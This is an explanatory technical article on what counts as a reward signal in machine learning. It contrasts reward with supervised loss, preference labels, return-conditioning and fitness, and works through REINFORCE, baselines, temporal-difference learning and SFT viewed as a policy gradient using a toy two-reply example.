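# What counts as a reward signal: how reward differs from supervised loss, preference labels, return-conditioning and evolutionary fitness

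## Five signals that are often called reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries out actions, receives a number for what it did, and changes so that actions with high numbers become more common. The number is the reward. In loose talk about AI, "reward" can also mean the error that a network reduces on labelled examples, a person's choice between two answers, a target score included in a model's input, or, by analogy, an organism's reproductive success. Each of these signals influences what a learning system ends up doing, and some algebra can sometimes turn one into another. But they apply to different things and act at different times, so an argument about a system's incentives can go wrong just because two people have different signals in mind.

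### The parts of a learning program

A learning program contains adjustable numbers called *parameters*. These determine its *policy*, the rule that gives the probability of each possible output in each situation. A chess program's outputs are moves, and a language model's are tokens (words or fragments of words).

Training changes the parameters, and most current methods do this by *gradient steps*. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, showing how much a small change in that parameter would raise or lower some measured quantity. The training software computes the slopes, shifts every parameter a little in the favourable direction, and repeats.

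The *environment* is whatever lies outside the learner, responds to its outputs and supplies its next input, such as a board and an opponent, a road, or a person typing. An *episode* is one complete run of this exchange, such as a game, after which the environment resets. Rewards may arrive at several points in an episode. An action's *return* is the sum of the rewards that follow it, and many methods discount the later ones.

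### One program, two replies

Consider about the smallest learning problem there is. A program receives a question and answers with reply A or reply B. B is the better reply. The program picks B with probability p = 0.2 and A with probability 0.8, and a single parameter z sets p through the logistic function:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. At z = 0 the two replies are equally likely. A probability of 0.2 corresponds to z = ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39.

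The slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 at the starting point, so raising z by 0.1 raises p from 0.20 to about 0.216. The slope is steepest at p = 0.5 and shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, so a program that almost never picks B needs a large change in z before B becomes common. Training can change only z here, so it is easy to see what any given signal does.

### What each signal attaches to, and when it acts

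**Supervised loss.** In supervised learning, someone supplies the correct outputs in advance. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, describe the training data as pairs of an input and a correct output, and the loss as a measure of the difference between the correct output and the program's own. The usual loss is 0 for a match and 1 for a miss when the outputs are categories, and the squared difference when they are quantities. The loss therefore depends on both an output and its target, and it takes effect during the update, when the gradient step moves in the direction that reduces it.

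Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model further so that it gives high probability to example answers. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write the loss as the negative logarithm of the model's probability of the example answer. If the example answer is B, to which the two-reply program gives probability 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, about 1.61, and it approaches zero as that probability approaches 1. The loss can be computed without the program producing any reply. The signal is also dense, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) puts it, because every token of a long example answer is a separate target.

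**Reward.** A reward is a number that scores what the learner actually did, either in a single output or over a whole episode of outputs. The update uses it to make that behaviour more or less likely. Suppose a grader gives 1 for reply B and 0 for reply A. The expected reward for the two-reply program is then 0.2, but the grader can't score a reply until the program produces one. In Jiang and colleagues' formulas, the SFT loss is an average over a fixed collection of questions and answers, while the reinforcement learning objective is an average over answers that the model itself generates. A reward scores the reply without identifying the right one, so it is evaluative feedback, whereas a labelled answer is instructive.

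A reward may also be far coarser than a loss. A language model can write hundreds of tokens and receive one number for all of them, and the learning method then has to determine how much each token contributed. This is *credit assignment*, the part of a learning method that attributes a result to particular outputs or parameters. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, reinforcement learning algorithms recover a signal for each step by estimating how good each situation or action is and using the estimates as weights.

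**Preference label.** A preference label records which of two outputs a judge, human or machine, preferred, without scoring either one. In the example, the label would be "B over A", which doesn't show whether B is excellent or just less bad than A. Developers often use such labels to train a second model, a *reward model*, whose scores then serve as rewards. The labels then affect the answering program only through those scores. Other methods use the labels directly in a loss for the answering program.

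A **stated return** is a score that goes into the model along with the question. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses the kind of network that underlies language models to generate actions from past situations, past actions and the return the user wants. During training, the return describes how well a recorded run of behaviour went. At run time, the user sets it to the level they want, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as "inference by desired return". The two-reply program would need an extra input for this, such as "score 1" or "score 0", and p would depend on that input as well as on z. Changing the input can change the reply immediately, without changing any parameters.

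This technique is called *return-conditioning*. "Conditioning" here comes from probability theory, as in the probability of reply B conditional on a return of 1. Conditioning a model on a value means supplying that value as an input. Psychologists use the same word for training animals. Barto and Dietterich explain that in instrumental conditioning, what the animal does helps determine what happens next, whereas in classical, or Pavlovian, conditioning, its responses don't influence the events the experimenter controls. The word "reinforcement" comes from that research, but the "conditioned" in "return-conditioned" does not, and it doesn't imply that high returns have strengthened a habit. A return-conditioned model can learn from records of bad play as well as good, each with its return attached.

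**Fitness.** Fitness is how much a whole variant contributes to the next generation. The variant may be an organism or, inside a computer, a complete setting of the parameters. In a population of a thousand copies of the two-reply program, each with its own z, the copies that answer well leave offspring with slightly altered values of z, and the others die out. This selection by fitness changes the population's average z, even if no individual copy's z changes during its lifetime.

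In nature, fitness is a biologist's description of which variants leave descendants, not a number the organism receives. It is often expressed on a relative scale, where a genotype with fitness 0.8 reproduces four-fifths as successfully as the reference type. A programmer who runs an evolutionary algorithm, however, usually does compute a score and copies variants according to it.

### What counts as reinforcement learning

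Some of the disagreement over these signals is about words. In Arbital's *Reinforcement learning and linguistic convention*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives "reinforcement learning" its broadest meaning, using it for every method that works from concrete feedback, such as prediction accuracy or the score in a game. He had been calling all of these methods "supervised" learning, but decided that this was probably a mistake. His usage assumes little more than that the objective takes the form of numerical rewards that the algorithm actually receives.

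The other terms in the definition are also broad. Actions include cognitive ones, such as forming a representation of the input. The environment is whatever process computes the rewards and observations, which could be a human reviewer or software that checks solutions to logic problems. The definition doesn't require a sequence of decisions. Supervised learning is therefore a special case, since the labelled data and the loss function together define a reward. Christiano borrows the informal definition, learning what to do so as to maximise a numerical reward, from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. He concedes that his use of it is much broader than what people normally mean, and probably broader than what Sutton and Barto had in mind.

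Barto and Dietterich stay closer to ordinary usage. For them, reinforcement learning applies when examples of the desired behaviour are unavailable but somebody can still score attempts. They describe two ways its task differs from that of supervised learning. A supervised learner receives inputs from a fixed distribution and tries to predict well across all of it, whereas a reinforcement learner, in the simplest case, chooses which options to try and looks for the single best one.

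But they also write that anyone can convert a supervised task into a reinforcement learning task by treating smaller losses as larger rewards, a concession Christiano quotes from Barto. They add that it is not clear why one would want to, since the converted problem is harder. The two camps therefore agree about the mathematics here but differ over what to call the result.

Jiang and colleagues use the term more narrowly, reserving it for online reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from interaction rather than from stored data. That would exclude the method in *Decision Transformer*, which learns from stored data, although the paper is subtitled "Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling". Barto and Dietterich remark that researchers do not thoroughly agree on these matters, and they doubt that searching for definitive definitions is very useful.

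That seems right about the label, but the differences may still be real. Whatever we call their training signals, a program that has only studied a good driver's steering may well behave differently on the road from one that has driven a simulated car into a ditch a few hundred times.

### Four questions inside one

People often say that the real difference between reinforcement learning and supervised learning is that in reinforcement learning the signal depends on the learner's actions. In the Arbital note, Christiano writes that supervised learning makes the simplifying assumption that the information the algorithm receives does not depend on its behaviour. The algorithm then doesn't need to explore and can reuse the same data repeatedly. This distinction is helpful, but "depends on" has at least four meanings here, and a signal can depend on the learner's actions in one sense but not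 in another.

A supervised loss can vary with the learner's output. In the two-reply program, if B is the labelled answer and the loss is 0 for a match and 1 for a miss, reply A gets a 1 and reply B gets a 0. This is ordinary supervised learning, so when people say that a loss is independent of the learner's behaviour, they cannot mean that the number is the same whatever the learner outputs.

*Does the output determine what the learner finds out?* Barto and Dietterich describe a person walking around with a mobile phone, looking for reception. The signal indicator measures reception only where the person is standing, so it doesn't show which way to walk or how strong the signal is on the next corner. In the supervised version of the task, somebody tells the person where reception is best in a number of example locations. For the two-reply program, the question is whether it learns anything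 about reply B after giving reply A. Christiano's remarks about exploration and reusable data are mostly about this question.

*Do later inputs or targets change because of the output?* Walking around with a phone doesn't change the phone masts, but steering a car changes its next position. Barto and Dietterich describe a program that learns to steer from a record of a good human driver, with the car's position as the input and the human's steering as the target. The human never lets the right-hand wheels leave the road, so the record contains no examples of how to steer once they have. One wrong output near the edge of the lane puts the car in that position, and the program faces an input unlike any in its training. They point out that the program could be 99.99% correct on the positions the human visited, and a single error could still lead to an arbitrarily bad outcome.

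Targets can change as well as inputs. Temporal-difference methods learn to estimate future reward. They set the target for the present situation using the learner's own estimates for later ones, so the target changes as those estimates change. In the two-reply case, the question is whether replying A today changes the questions that arrive tomorrow or the answers that tomorrow's graders count as good.

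*Does the update credit the output for those later changes?* An output can have consequences that the learning method ignores. Suppose reply A leads people to come back the next day with easier questions, on which the program scores well. One designer might grade each reply on its own, while another might add the next day's scores to the return of today's reply. Users behave the same way in both designs, but only the second design's update explicitly credits reply A for the next day's easier questions. A training procedure can also give such credit without anyone having planned it, which is how a hidden incentive can arise.

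The car example works the same way, but with a penalty. Barto and Dietterich note that a reinforcement learner that receives a large negative reward for crashing can learn to avoid the edge of the lane, because positions there tend to come before crashes. This requires an update that carries the penalty back to the steering a few seconds before the crash. A method that judged each steering action only by its immediate reward would penalize only the last one before the crash.

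## How a reward changes a policy

A learning method needs a rule for turning a numerical reward into a change in parameters before it can assign a penalty for a crash to the steering that led to it. The two-reply program shows this rule in its simplest form. It gives one reply and receives one grade, so it is clear which output the grade applies to.

### One update in numbers

The basic rule is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out for networks whose units choose their outputs at random. The program samples a reply using its current probabilities, and a grader returns a reward r. The training software then works out how a small change in the parameter would alter the logarithm of the probability of the reply the program gave, and moves the parameter in proportion to that slope and to the reward:

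change in z = α × (r − b) × slope of ln(probability of the sampled reply)

Here α is the learning rate, a positive number that sets the step size, and b is a baseline, which can be zero for now. With the logistic function, the slope is 1 − p if the program sampled reply B and −p if it sampled reply A. At p = 0.2, the two slopes are 0.8 and −0.2.

Suppose again that B earns 1 and A earns 0, and let α be 1 for simplicity. z rises by 0.8 when the program samples B and doesn't change when it samples A, because the reward of 0 makes the product 0. The program samples B a fifth of the time, so the average change in z is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

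That is also the slope of the expected reward with respect to z, since the expected reward here is p and its slope is p(1 − p) = 0.16. So the average update moves z in the direction that increases expected reward, although the program never computes the expected reward or its slope. Williams proves more generally that if all parameters share one learning rate, the average update equals that rate times the gradient of expected reward. In practice, the learning rate α is far below 1. At α = 0.1, one sampled B raises p from 0.200 to about 0.213.

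The logarithm corrects for the program sampling some replies more often than others. If the program used the slope of the probability itself, each sampled B would move z by 0.16, but B turns up only a fifth of the time, so the average move would shrink to 0.032. Dividing by the probability of the sampled reply corrects this, and the slope of the logarithm is that quotient, 0.16 / 0.2 = 0.8.

This procedure uses the reward only as a multiplier in the update. The program does not receive the reward as an input when it answers, and we can't tell from the arithmetic whether a trained program ever aims at reward.

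### Baselines and groups

Now suppose the grader gives 1 to every reply. Sampling B moves z by 0.8 and sampling A moves it by −0.2, so the average change is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0. A reward that doesn't depend on the output can still move the parameter on individual samples, but the changes average to zero.

Subtracting a fixed number from every reward does not change the average update, because the subtracted part contributes zero to it. The baseline b is such a number, and a natural choice for it is the expected reward, which is 0.2 in the example. The table compares the updates with and without the baseline, and adds a case in which the grader gives a reward of 101 for B and 100 for A.

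| Reply sampled | How often | Rewards 1 and 0, no baseline | Rewards 1 and 0, baseline 0.2 | Rewards 101 and 100, no baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 80.8 |
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 0.04 | −20 |
| Average | | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

With the baseline, reply A also changes z. Its reward of 0 is below the baseline, so the update raises z by 0.04 and makes A slightly less likely. The standard deviation of the updates also falls from 0.32 to 0.24. In the last column, the average update is still 0.16, but a single update could raise z from −1.39 to almost 80, after which the program would practically never give reply A again. The average update depends on how the rewards for different outputs compare, so a reward of 100 doesn't mean that an output is good.

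The proof requires that the baseline not depend on the output the program has just sampled. A running average of earlier rewards meets this condition, and so does an estimate based on the current question. Williams's theorem gives no reason to prefer one permitted baseline to another, as he notes. His evidence for adaptive baselines comes from simulations, where they often made learning much faster. In the two-reply example, a baseline of 0.8 is better than the expected reward, because it removes the noise by making the update exactly 0.16 whichever reply the program samples.

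Developers of language models often compute the baseline from a group of answers. In these group-relative methods, the model answers the same question several times, and the software subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If the two-reply program produces one B and four As, the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so B gets (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = 2 and each A gets (0 − 0.2) / 0.4 = −0.5. These normalised scores, usually called *advantages*, replace r − b in the update.

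With the division, z moves by 0.4 instead of 0.16, averaged over this group. The division also gives a rare success more weight, so one B among a hundred replies would have an advantage of about 10. If all five replies earn the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the group doesn't change the program. With p = 0.2, all five replies are A about 33% of the time.

Strictly speaking, the group mean breaks the condition on baselines, because the mean includes each answer's own reward. The effect is small here. Before the division, including that reward shrinks the average update by a fifth in groups of five and leaves its direction unchanged.

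### Evaluative feedback and exploration

None of these updates used the information that B was the right reply. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, explains the difference between evaluative and instructive feedback through the error signal of a supervised network. That signal gives an error for each output, showing which way the output should move. Evaluative feedback may indicate how large the learner's error was, or only whether it succeeded, but not which way to change the outputs. Instructive feedback is the same whatever the learner did, because the right answer doesn't depend on the learner's answer.

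A grade for one reply doesn't identify the best reply, and this matters more when there are many to choose from. With two possible replies, a bad grade for A is a reason to try B. With a thousand, a bad grade for one doesn't show which of the other 999 to try, and a good grade doesn't show that none of them is better.

REINFORCE relies on variation in a policy's outputs to determine how to change the policy. Williams describes such algorithms as measuring the correlation between changes in what a unit does and changes in the reward that follows, and without variation there is no correlation to measure. If the two-reply program gave B with probability 0.001, it would produce about a thousand replies, on average, before its first B, and until then the rewards of 0 for A would not change it. With supervised learning, a label of "B" would change it from the first example.

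This is why evaluative feedback forces a learner to *explore*, which means trying outputs that don't look best given what it knows. Barto and Dietterich also give a logical reason. A reply is best only in comparison with the alternatives, so a learner can't recognise the best reply just by looking at it and has to examine worse ones too. Someone looking for a name in a telephone directory, by contrast, can recognise it on sight and stop.

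Their person with the mobile phone has the same problem, but doesn't have to start the search again with every call. Someone who remembers where an earlier call worked can go straight back there, and with enough such memories may hardly need to search at all. Barto and Dietterich regard this combination of search and long-term memory as the core of reinforcement learning. In the two-reply program, the memory is the value of z.

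When the person explores by calling from an untested street corner, they give up the chance to make that call from a spot known to work. Researchers call this the conflict between exploration and *exploitation*, which means using what the learner already knows to collect reward. Supervised learning doesn't have this conflict unless the learner can choose its own training examples.

Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* describes some simple compromises between exploration and exploitation. A learner can usually take the action it currently estimates to be best and, with a small probability ε, pick one at random. Or it can always choose at random, but give higher probabilities to actions it estimates to be better. A learner could also explore by working through the alternatives systematically.

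REINFORCE explores because the policy itself is random, so exploration fades as the policy becomes more certain, which can happen too early. Williams discusses a close relative of the two-reply program that adjusts p directly and receives rewards of 0 or 1. On average, each update favours the better action, but the program eventually settles on one action for good, and there is always some chance that it settles on the worse one. If graders sometimes approve reply A, an early run of approvals can make B so rare that the program stops learning about it. Williams compares this to a random walk that ends when it reaches either of two barriers. Even if the walk tends to drift right, it can end at the left barrier.

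### The law of effect

The idea behind these updates dates back at least to 1911, when the psychologist Edward Thorndike stated the *law of effect*. Under this law, an animal's tendency to act in a certain way grows stronger if a satisfying state of affairs follows the action. Barto and Dietterich explain that "reinforcement" in this line of research means an event that comes in the right relation to a response and makes that response more probable in the same situation. This is close to a description of the REINFORCE update. Thorndike's law refers to satisfaction, but the update requires only a number. Barto remarks in his chapter on the basal ganglia that evaluative feedback need not involve pleasure or pain.

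In a Pavlovian experiment, unlike an instrumental one, food follows the bell whatever the animal does. The equivalent in the two-reply program is the grader whose rewards don't depend on the reply. The average update there is zero, so a policy update of this kind needs rewards that vary with what the learner does.

An animal can still learn from the bell that food is coming. Learning to predict reward helps with learning how to act, and Barto notes that one method for learning these predictions, temporal-difference learning, is also the basis of a model of Pavlovian conditioning. The likeness between machines and animals has limits. Psychologists don't use the term "reinforcement learning", and Barto and Dietterich quote the neuroscientist Peter Dayan's remark that reinforcement learning has a "tortuous relationship" with ideas about conditioning.

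### From one step to many

So far each reply has led only to a grade. Researchers call this one-step case a *bandit* problem, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. The learner faces several levers with unknown average payouts, and pulling one has no effect on the next pull. In a *contextual* bandit, each pull comes with a situation, such as a user's question, and the best lever depends on that situation, but the pull still doesn't influence which situation comes next. In a *sequential* task, an action does influence later situations, so it can be worth taking for what it makes possible later.

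Suppose the program receives a vague question. It can answer at once, with a 20% chance of being right, or ask the user what they meant. Asking earns no reward in itself, but once the user clarifies, the program has a 90% chance of answering correctly. A correct answer earns a reward of 1. If only the next reward counted, the program would answer at once, because the expected reward is 0.2 for answering and 0 for asking.

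A sequential method looks at the return instead. Write the rewards that follow an action at time t as r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on. The discounted return is then

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and later rewards gain weight as γ approaches 1. Barto explains that discounting is mathematically the simplest way to handle interactions that might go on forever. When every episode ends after a limited number of steps, γ can be exactly 1.

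With γ = 0.9, four quantities that people often run together have different sizes in the example:

- The **reward** for asking is 0.
- The **return** after asking is 0.9 if the later answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A return belongs to one actual run.
- A **value** is an expected return. Asking has a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and answering at once has a value of 0.2. If the policy asks half the time, the value of the starting situation is their average, 0.505.
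- The **advantage** of an action is its value minus the value of the situation in which the program takes it. For asking this is 0.81 − 0.505 = 0.305, and for answering at once it is −0.305.

Values and advantages depend on the policy. If the program always asked, the value of the starting situation would be 0.81 and asking would have an advantage of zero, even though it would be just as useful to the user. The earlier scores of 2 and −0.5 are rough estimates of advantages, based on only five samples and then rescaled.

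The program has to learn these values from experience, and temporal-difference learning does this by passing credit back through later situations. Barto gives the basic form of the rule, which the learner applies after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the estimated value of situation s, r is the reward for the step, and s′ is the next situation. The quantity in square brackets is the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between the target and the old estimate.

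Both estimates in the example start at zero, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. On the first run, the program asks and then answers correctly. Asking brings no reward and leads to the clarified question, whose estimated value is still 0, so the error for that step is 0. The correct answer brings a reward of 1, which raises the estimate for the clarified question to 0.5. On the second run, asking again brings no reward, but the clarified question now has an estimated value of 0.5. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, which raises the estimate for the vague question to 0.225, so some credit for the correct answer has moved back one step.

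An *actor-critic* method uses that error to train the policy. The critic estimates values, and the actor chooses actions. The error of 0.45 serves as the grade for asking, so asking becomes more likely even though its own reward is zero. If the critic's estimates were exactly right, the average error for asking would equal the advantage of asking, 0.305. Barto says the critic lets the actor improve its long-run results while learning from immediate feedback alone.

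Williams's episodic REINFORCE does without a critic. The program finishes the episode, receives one reward, and applies it to the log-probabilities of all its outputs together. If it asks a question and then answers correctly, both actions get the full credit. Every action therefore gets the same credit or blame, including those that made no difference. Williams found this version especially slow and attributed the slowness to this uniform credit. When rewards arrive during the episode, he suggests a better division based on the fact that an action can't cause an earlier reward.

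The critic's estimates are only as good as the information in each situation. If "clarified question" covers cases with very different prospects, they all get the same estimate. Methods that score whole policies don't need informative situations, but Barto notes that their credit assignment is coarser and that it is hard to evaluate an entire policy efficiently.

### Language models: one long answer or many steps

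Software can compute a language model's reward on problems whose answers it can check. It can compare the final answer to a maths problem with a known one, or run the model's code against tests for a programming problem. The simplest scheme gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, as in the two-reply example. The software doesn't need to evaluate the reasoning that came before the answer.

Jordan (2025) describes text generation as a sequential task in which the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward is 0 until the whole text is scored at the end. In *Learning from Feedback and Experience*, Mishra-Sharma defines the goal as maximizing the expected sum of rewards, without a discount. With this reward and this goal, every token in an answer has the same return. If a correct answer of 500 tokens scores 1, the first 499 tokens each have a reward of 0, but all 500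 have a return of 1.

This makes the task much more like a contextual bandit than it looks from the notation. Nothing outside the model responds while it writes, and each new situation is just the old text plus one token. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the answer's log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Raising the log-probability of the answer as a single action is therefore the same update as raising that of every token with the same weight. For this kind of training, we can treat a 500-token answer either as 500 actions or as one action chosen from an astronomical number. The distinction would matter if the developers trained a critic to estimate the chances of success partway through, because different tokens could then get different amounts of credit.

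Agents that use tools face a fully sequential task. A coding agent, for example, may run a program, read the error message, edit a file and run the program again. The error message comes from outside the model and depends on what the agent did, and the edit is still there at the next step. The update raises or lowers the log-probabilities of only the agent's own tokens, but those tokens affect the tool outputs that the agent reads next.

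The learning method may still treat the whole run as a single action. If the only reward comes from a test at the end, and the software gives every token the same advantage, a pointless file search in a successful run gets as much credit per token as the edit that fixed the bug. The difference can emerge over many runs, because useful edits occur more often in successful runs than pointless searches do, but this is the slow kind of credit assignment that Williams described. Developers can speed it up with a critic or with rewards for intermediate steps. But intermediate rewards can cause problems because they change what the program learns to maximise. A chess program that earns reward for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

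## Supervised loss, and when it can be rewritten as reward

Suppose the two-reply program has a labelled answer, B, instead of a grader. The loss, −ln p, has a slope of −(1 − p) with respect to z, so a gradient descent step with α = 1 and p = 0.2 raises z by 0.8. REINFORCE takes that step only when the program samples B, whereas supervised training takes it on every update, regardless of what the program would have sampled. The first step raises p to about 0.36, so the next step on the label B raises z by 0.64.

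The loss −ln p is the simplest case of *cross-entropy*. If the targets vary, and q(y) is the share of labels that name reply y, the cross-entropy is

−Σ q(y) × ln(probability the program gives y)

Suppose 70% of labellers write B and 30% write A. The average step is then 0.7 × (1 − p) − 0.3 × p, or 0.7 − p, which is zero at p = 0.7, so the program ends up matching the labellers' split.

Suppose the same people grade replies instead, where 70% approve B when they see it, 30% approve A, and each approval gives a reward of 1. The expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), whose slope with respect to z is 0.4 × p(1 − p). This is positive at every p between 0 and 1, so the average update keeps making B more likely. The same opinions therefore train the program to match the mixture when collected as labels, but to give the more popular reply when collected as grades.

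### The same step as a policy gradient

A *policy gradient* is an update that follows, on average, the slope of expected reward, as REINFORCE does. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, show that the SFT step can take this form too. Write π(y) for the probability the model gives to reply y, and y* for the target. The SFT step is the slope of ln π(y*). Now take an average over replies that the model samples itself:

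average of [1/π(y)] × [1 if y = y*, otherwise 0] × slope of ln π(y)

The middle term is a reward for an exact match, so every reply except the target contributes zero. The target is sampled with probability π(y*), which the weight 1/π(y*) cancels, leaving the gradient of ln π(y*).

In the two-reply program, the exact-match reward alone gives an average update of 0.16. Multiplying this by the weight, 1/0.2 = 5, gives 0.8, the same as the update from the label.

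The equality holds only on average. The sampling version would move z by 4 a fifth of the time and leave it unchanged otherwise, whereas training on the label moves z by 0.8 every time. Wu and colleagues call their reformulation a theoretical lens, and they still train on the example answers directly.

*Distill Where You Fail* (Han, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) writes SFT as a policy gradient without the 1/π weight. It treats the answers as samples from the teacher that wrote them and sets the advantage of every token to 1. So we can describe SFT as learning from the teacher's replies with a constant advantage, or as learning from replies treated as the model's own, with a weight of 1/π to correct for the fact that the teacher wrote them.

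### Removing the weight

Wu and colleagues blame this weight for much of SFT's weakness on unfamiliar problems. They argue that when the model gives the target a low probability, the weight becomes very large, which makes training unstable and encourages the model to memorise rare answers.

The toy example supports only part of this. At p = 0.001 the weight is 1,000, but the program would sample the target only once in a thousand replies, so the SFT step in this example is 1 − p, which never exceeds 1. SFT does emphasize surprising targets much more than an exact-match reward would. At p = 0.001, the step from a label is 0.999, while the average reward update is p(1 − p), about 0.001.

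Their correction, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies the loss by the model's probability of the target and treats that multiplier as a constant when computing the slope. In the example, the step shrinks from 0.8 to 0.16. For long answers, they apply the correction to each token separately, because weights for whole answers are numerically unstable. If every token in a 500-token answer has probability 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻²³, and multiplying by that would almost stop learning.

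They fine-tuned several models on 100,000 worked maths solutions and tested them on five sets of maths problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in maths, averaged 15.92% before fine-tuning, 18.01% after ordinary SFT and 31.58% after DFT. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, a larger model in the same family scored 6.68% before fine-tuning, 2.48% after SFT and 8.56% after DFT.

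Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, start from the same identity but object that the implicit reward goes to only one answer per question and that the weight is unbounded. Their method, Group Fine-Tuning, uses a group of eight answers to each question, one from an expert, three from a stronger model and four from the learner. It scores them against the group's mean, as group-relative reinforcement learning does. It also applies Wu and colleagues' correction only to tokens whose probability is below a threshold, so the model can still learn moderately unfamiliar tokens at full strength.

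On the MATH problems, Gan and colleagues' version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 60.66% after SFT, 64.35% after DFT and 70.50% after Group Fine-Tuning. Wu and colleagues had reported 43.76% for SFT and 64.89% for DFT on 500 problems of the same kind. The DFT scores nearly agree, but DFT's lead over SFT falls from 21 points to under 4, mostly because Gan and colleagues' SFT baseline is much stronger. The evaluations differ, so we can't say which baseline is fairer, but the large gain Wu and colleagues reported looks fragile.

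Whether DFT helps also depends on the subject. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions. The average score was 31.38% before training, 33.37% after SFT and 29.19% after DFT. They attribute the drop after DFT to a feedback loop. DFT gives more weight to answers to which the model already assigns high probability, which makes those answers even more likely, and the model drifts while learning from less and less of its data. This would do the most harm when training is meant to teach unfamiliar facts.

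Their remedy adds a penalty on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the original model and the one in training. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × ln[P(y)/Q(y)]

It is zero when the two are identical. With the penalty, the medical average rose to 42.03%.

Zhu and colleagues also describe a looser relation between loss and reward, in which SFT raises a lower bound on the expected reward. For the two-reply program with an exact-match reward, the expected reward is p, which is always at least 1 + ln p. At p = 0.2 this bound is −0.61, too low to be useful, but it rises with p and equals the expected reward at p = 1. Reducing the supervised loss therefore raises the bound, but the bound is weak for a model that rarely produces the right answer.

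### Why the conversion runs only one way

Rewriting a supervised loss as a reward still requires a label. Computing an exact-match reward means comparing the model's output with the target, and a developer who has the target has no reason to wait for the model to produce it.

The implicit reward for a reply falls as the program gives that reply more often, so SFT does not maximise a fixed reward. With the 70/30 labels, the implicit reward is 0.7/p for reply B and 0.3/(1 − p) for reply A, where p is the program's probability of giving B. At p = 0.2 these are 3.5 and 0.375, so training makes B more likely. At p = 0.7 both are 1, and a reward that is the same for every reply produces no average change, so training stops at the labellers' mixture.

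Turning a loss into a reward is easy, but Barto and Dietterich argue that in general there is no way to turn a reward into a loss. In the simple case they consider, the reinforcement learner has to find the choice with the highest reward without being told which it is.

For the person looking for phone reception, we could define the loss as the signal strength at the best location minus the signal strength at their current location. But they can't compute this without knowing the best location, and if they knew it, they could go there without needing the loss.

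Another idea is to record locations and signal strengths, fit a model to predict the signal, and go wherever the prediction is highest. Barto and Dietterich point out that accurate prediction is the wrong goal here. Suppose three street corners have signal strengths of 2, 3 and 5. Predictions of 0, 0 and 1 have a mean squared error of about 9.7, but a person following them would still go to the best corner. Predictions of 2, 3 and 2.9 have an error of only about 1.5, but the person would go to the wrong one. The fit also depends on where the person has already walked, so they still have to decide where to explore.

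Rewards can be converted into labels in some special cases. If graders score every possible reply to a question, the best one can serve as the label. In the two-reply program, where rewards are 1 and 0, a single score can be enough, because a zero for A means that B is right. A language model has far too many possible replies for this to work.

Rewriting the loss doesn't change where the data come from. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) notes that in SFT the training data don't depend on the current model. The average over the model's own replies in Wu and colleagues' formula is only a way of writing the sum, and the training examples stay the same however the model's replies change.

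### Whose outputs, and what kind of feedback

When people contrast supervised and reinforcement learning, they often conflate two distinctions that can vary separately: whether the training data come from the learner's own outputs or someone else's, and whether the feedback is instructive or evaluative.

| Whose outputs produced the data | Instructive feedback | Evaluative feedback |
|---|---|---|
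| Someone else's | SFT on example answers | Learning from logged rewards |
| The learner's own | DAgger, on-policy distillation | Ordinary reinforcement learning |

**Learning from logged rewards.** Suppose an older program gave A and B equally often, and graders scored its replies. The new program gives B with probability 0.2, so the software can weight each logged B by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Half the logged replies are Bs, each with a step of 0.8 before weighting, so the average update is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16, the same as REINFORCE would give. But if the older program never gave B, the log contains no grade for B, and reweighting can't supply one.

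Negative rewards can cause problems when a model trains on a fixed log of replies. If a model instead learns from its own replies, it samples a bad reply less often as the reply's probability falls, so the penalties fade. A fixed log keeps the bad reply in the training data, and the penalties can push its log-probability down without end unless the software reweights or limits them. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes a simple way to prevent this by deleting the examples with negative rewards and weighting the others by their reward. SFT is then the case in which every remaining reward is 1 and the source of the data doesn't depend on the model.

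Stéphane Ross and colleagues introduced **DAgger** ("dataset aggregation") in 2011. The learner acts, an expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on the growing collection. In the driving example, the program would steer, and the human would then say how to steer from the positions it reached, including those with two wheels off the road. The feedback is as instructive as in ordinary supervised learning, but the learner's mistakes now affect which examples it trains on. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) cites this work as showing that learning from one's own behaviour can do better than ordinary supervised learning, even when the same expert supervises both.

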